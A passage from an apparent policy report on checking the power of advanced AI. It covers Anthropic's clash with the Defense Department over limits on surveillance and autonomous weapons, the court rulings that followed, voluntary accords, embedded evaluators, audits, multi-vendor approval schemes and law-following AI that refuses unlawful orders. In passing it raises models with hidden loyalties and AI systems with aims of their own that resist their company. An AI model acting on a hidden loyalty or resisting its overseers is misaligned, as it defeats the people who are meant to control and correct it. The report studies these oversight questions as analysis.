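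The company is more likely to keep a pledge that applies only when it is ahead, though such a pledge commits it to less. Anthropic also now publishes safety plans and reports on its models' risks, which help outsiders see what it is doing. Neither change gives anyone else the power to make Anthropic pause.

### A supplier's limits on the military

Anthropic also tried to limit what a government could do with its AI. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms of use for the Defense Department ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons would attack people without human control.

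The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the quarrel that followed. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude. The department did not treat the limits as a danger at the time. It cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

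That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI would do for surveillance.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold "any veto power" over his department. If the company still refused after three days, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

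Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. The department then formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on March 9.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures later that month. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude," as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On August 27 she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, had denied the company a fair process, and had misused the supply chain law. She rejected a separate claim based on the separation of powers.

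By then the government had backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic could secretly access its models inside military systems. Lin also pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before calling it a threat.

The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the second designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing the military's access to AI during a war. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

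The two courts applied different laws. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever Anthropic's reasons. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

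Trump had nominated both judges in the majority, and another Republican president had nominated the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson. In her view, the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a report carried by Formosa Deportiva.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. It was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

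For now, the department can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in department work, but the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Lin's judgment against the wider measures also stands. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create serious trouble for Anthropic's customers.

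### Why the limits did not hold

Anthropic's contract was close to a parchment barrier, because the company had no reliable way to find out whether the department had broken it. The company's real power was to refuse to sell, which gave it little leverage while the department could buy from somebody else. In January Hegseth had told his department to require every contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use", so a competitor that demanded the same limits would have put its own contracts at risk.

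Competitors were therefore in the position of group A in Weingast's game. A rival gains customers by staying out of the quarrel, although the government may turn on it next. Firms that jointly refused to sell might also be accused of breaking antitrust law.

Many others did support Anthropic. The docket that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reproduces lists briefs from OpenAI and Google employees acting in their personal capacities, technology trade associations and 149 former judges. In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians joined the call for a rehearing (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). These supporters can try to persuade judges, but only the companies that sell AI could withhold it from the military.

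There is a good case against giving a supplier this kind of power. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when it relies on a company's AI and the company keeps control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company that could decide which wars its customers fought would itself be a dangerous holder of advanced AI.

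Lin's ruling gave Anthropic no such power, however. She accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but objected to it punishing the one it had rejected. In Montesquieu's terms, a right to refuse without punishment is a power to reject, not a power to enact.

A contractual limit is hard to enforce if the supplier cannot see what the customer does. Training the limit into the model can make it self-enforcing, but the majority in the Washington ruling treated such training as a reason the government may exclude the supplier. Congress could change this by amending the law to exempt companies that openly disclose their restrictions.

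Punishment on this scale might have made a smaller company give in. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but it still had enough investor support to list its shares on Nasdaq on November 19. Its other customers gave it some independence from the government.

### An accord without an enforcer

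On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press headlined its report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

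It could still be useful as a focal point. If a company dismisses its auditor, its employees, customers and rivals can all see that it has departed from terms that six leading companies publicly accepted. But they also need a reason to act. A customer who gets the best available system from that company may overlook the dismissal, as partisan voters often do when their own side breaks a rule.

Trump said he would choose the person who oversees the accord. A president may be less willing to act against a company that helps him than against one that embarrasses him. The accord's safeguards also apply inside the companies, so they do nothing to stop a president from misusing AI himself.

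### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works beside the engineers can notice a problem months before the public uses the model. She might also discover that a few executives are keeping the most capable system for themselves.

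Detecting violations deters a ruler only if an effective response is likely enough to follow. The ruler in this report's opening example is deterred when the chance of defeat is at least 25 percent. If an evaluator has a 90 percent chance of noticing a violation, but there is only a 20 percent chance that anyone then acts effectively, the chance of defeat is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 percent, which is too low. If the evaluator notices only 60 percent of violations but the chance of an effective response is 50 percent, the chance of defeat is 30 percent, which is enough to deter the ruler.

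Embedded evaluators therefore need to report to somebody who can act, such as a regulator, a court or a board with secure support. They also need the right to publish and an income that does not depend on the company's approval. Otherwise they are in the same position as the Virginia governors whose salaries the legislature controlled.

A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment and expel its evaluators, but outsiders can recognize an expulsion much more easily than a hidden flaw in a model. The evaluators could make an expulsion even easier to recognize by publishing a short statement on the same day every month. If the statement did not appear, everyone would learn at once that something had gone wrong, as they do when a government cancels a scheduled election.

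This works only if the company still needs people who might respond when it expels its evaluators. A company that has to raise money, recruit engineers and sell to cautious customers has a lot to lose by expelling them, while one that has pulled far ahead of its rivals and can pay for its own computers has less.

### Audits required by law

Illinois law requires audits. A company cannot cancel a legal duty as it can a promise, so Illinois's approach does better than the accord on who can act. How much an audit reveals depends partly on who chooses and pays the auditor.

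Pollution auditing provides good evidence on this. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories. Auditors were assigned to these factories at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked their work.

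Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Under the new one, they were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much each one mattered. Pollution is also easier to measure than a secret loyalty in an AI model. An AI auditor may need the company's help to run a test, and may have weaker AI than the company does. Still, the auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly once the factories no longer controlled their work and pay, and the same reform would probably help with AI auditors.

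A state audit is also vulnerable to federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he told officials to use federal broadband money to pressure states. Congress could also override state laws. Illinois has no authority to audit how the Defense Department uses AI, so its law can restrain companies much better than it can restrain a president.

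### Access for Congress and the courts

If legislators and judges had AI as good as the executive's, as Hadshar wants, they would not have to rely on the executive to explain its own systems. A court, for example, could test the government's claims about how a program works.

The government took a step in this direction in August 2025, when the General Services Administration made an agreement to provide Claude to all three branches, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. But the agency belongs to the executive branch, so a president who ordered it to cancel a contract like this could take the system away from Congress and the courts as well as from his own departments.

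Madison thought one branch of government should not depend on another for its pay, and the same reasoning applies to its AI. Congress and the courts would be safer with separate contracts, their own technical staff and computers they control. They could also keep downloaded models, which a supplier cannot withdraw, although such models have usually been somewhat less capable than the best ones.

Access would still not make officials want to act, as Congress's response to the withheld spending of 2025 showed.

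### Buying from several providers

A government that buys AI from several companies is less exposed if one of them fails, raises its prices or has built a hidden loyalty into its model. But each company is also less able to restrain the government. Hegseth could dismiss Anthropic's objections because he had other suppliers.

Using AI systems from several companies can make an unlawful order more or less likely to fail, depending on how the buyer connects them. Suppose three systems from different companies each have an independent 50 percent chance of refusing the order. If any one of them can carry it out alone, the order fails only when all three refuse, which happens 12.5 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If all three have to agree, a single refusal is enough to stop the order, so it fails 87.5 percent of the time.

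The second arrangement resembles a legislature with several chambers. It would suit rare, dangerous decisions, such as shutting down a city's communications. It would be a bad way to answer routine letters, because three systems would also block many lawful actions by mistake. The calculation overstates the protection if the companies train their models on similar material, since the systems may then make the same choice.

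A president can also change the arrangement. If officials can connect one obedient system directly to the controls, the other two systems no longer matter. Somebody outside the executive has to be able to check whether the approvals are still in place, and to refuse to pay for the system if they are not.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors take another approach in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to the people they work for and will break the law for them. They propose designing agents that refuse to violate a core set of laws. The law could place duties directly on these agents without treating them as people or giving them rights.

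An agent that receives an unlawful order can see the violation directly and refuse before any harm occurs, whereas a court usually acts afterward. The agent does not need the self-interest that Madison looked for in officials, but somebody else needs a reason to preserve its training. Otherwise, as with Claude's constitution, a holder could remove the check by retraining or replacing the agent.

The approach would therefore be stronger if Congress required it for every system that exercises government power. A president could not then get around it by changing suppliers. Inspectors from outside the executive would test the systems, and courts would settle disputes about what the law requires. The check would again depend on the people whom the AI was supposed to help, but they would have a clear rule to defend. Anyone could understand that a minister who switched off the refusals had broken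 it.

An AI that refused only unlawful orders would also avoid part of the Anthropic dispute, because it would allow all the lawful uses the Defense Department asked for. The department could still complain that the system misjudged the law and blocked lawful orders.

But Anthropic had wanted more than this. It thought AI could make surveillance of Americans possible on a scale that legislators had not considered when they wrote the existing laws. A law-following system would carry out such surveillance if no law forbade it. Such a system protects citizens only as well as the laws do, so the legislature would have to keep those laws up to date. The system could even help a leader who had already captured the courts and the legislature.

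### Treating AI as a fourth power

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, want to extend checks and balances to AI itself. They argue that governments wrongly treat advanced AI as a product, platform or piece of infrastructure, and that regulators therefore mostly examine particular uses, after companies have made the important design choices. They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises.

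Their framework tracks how five kinds of power move among these actors: economic power, physical power, authority, control over what people know, and control over the stories people use to understand events. They treat AI as an actor because of its position and effects, as we already treat states and companies, without assuming that it is conscious or should have the rights of a person.

The framework helps identify power that a law about products would miss. For instance, a company might charge a fair price for a safe AI model and still gain great influence over what voters believe. The argument about late regulation also supports placing evaluators inside laboratories before a model's release.

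It is less clear how AI could be one of the powers that check the others. Madison thought each department needed a will of its own. An AI system that does what its company wants has no separate will, so giving it a role in government would give the company a second role. A system with its own aims might resist the company, but then people would need a way to resist the system. The proposal also depends on a liberal democracy that can already distribute power, and someone abusing their control of AI would attack that democracy.

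*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) gives AI agents a more limited role. The agents write detailed rules for their own work, ordinary software carries out the rules, and humans judge disputes and answer for the agents they own. This might help many owners control agents that trade with one another. But the design assumes that most owners are reasonable, so it offers little protection against a few very powerful owners who are not.

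### Local consent and a right to refuse

Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, begin by asking who has authorized an AI system to make public decisions, such as who receives welfare or housing. They draw on American constitutional law and on early modern Protestant ideas about shared authority and lawful resistance. Under their proposal, elected bodies would authorize such systems, and local institutions, including tribal governments and tenant councils, could reject them. Individuals could also refuse systems that impose moral views on them, even before suffering any harm.

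These local institutions could help with the coordination problem in Weingast's game. A tenant who objects to an algorithm on her own can easily lose her apartment, but a council can collect complaints, hire a lawyer and refuse on behalf of everyone in the building. Many separate councils would also be harder to bribe than one national official.

Local governments would still depend on others to respect a refusal. Mei and Broyde argue that they should be free to decline federal money that comes with conditions about AI, but a poor city may not be able to afford to decline it. A city also cannot refuse a national surveillance system run from elsewhere, though it can refuse to use an algorithm in its own housing office.

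One of Mei and Broyde's examples suggests a check that has worked fairly well. They criticize the idea that foreign companies follow European data rules out of admiration for European values. Meta, they point out, earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe, and in 2023 European regulators fined it a record €1.2 billion. It complies because disobedience is expensive. They think this shows that compliance is a poor measure of legitimacy, but a self-enforcing rule needs exactly this kind of incentive.

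European regulators can investigate and fine the company, and they have less reason than American officials to protect an American firm. Their power will last as long as the company wants European customers. A company that could earn enough elsewhere might leave, and a foreign government using AI against its own citizens would have no European revenue to lose.

### Would more holders make AI more dangerous?

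Many of these checks spread advanced AI among more people, and a common objection is that this could make accidents and misuse more likely. *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first released in 2013, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, where each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does.

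Anthropic's rewritten pledge is evidence for this concern, because the company tied its willingness to pause to its lead over competitors. A company with no close rivals could have made a stronger promise without risking its lead, but nobody else could then have done much if it had broken that promise.

Misuse also becomes more likely with more holders. If each of ten holders has an independent 5 percent chance of using its systems to do serious harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

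How bad this is depends on the kind of harm. If one of ten companies uses AI to spread propaganda, the other nine can help people detect and answer it, but if that company helps somebody release a deadly virus, the others may not be able to undo the damage. This is a good reason to share systems that find illegal spending while tightly controlling systems that can design weapons.

Some checks do not require adding another developer to the race. Giving Congress, auditors and courts access to an existing company's systems increases the number of people who can notice abuse. Governments can also limit how fast any one project pulls ahead, which matters because Powell's theory predicts trouble when power is about to shift suddenly.

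Using the same model, Armstrong and his colleagues found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's progress, since a team that knows it is slightly behind may take more risks to catch up. But companies cannot keep a promise to pause together unless each can tell whether the others have paused. Evaluators could help by reporting whether a company has followed its safety rules without revealing how capable its newest AI model is.

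If even a few separate projects seem too dangerous, a country could build one and divide control over it. Using the most powerful system for certain purposes might require approval from a court, a bipartisan committee of legislators and the agency that runs the system. This would avoid a domestic race while leaving several people able to refuse. It would do little about a race with other countries, and the approvals could be slow in an emergency. They would protect the public only if the people giving them answered to different superiors, since a president who could choose and dismiss all of them would still control the system alone.
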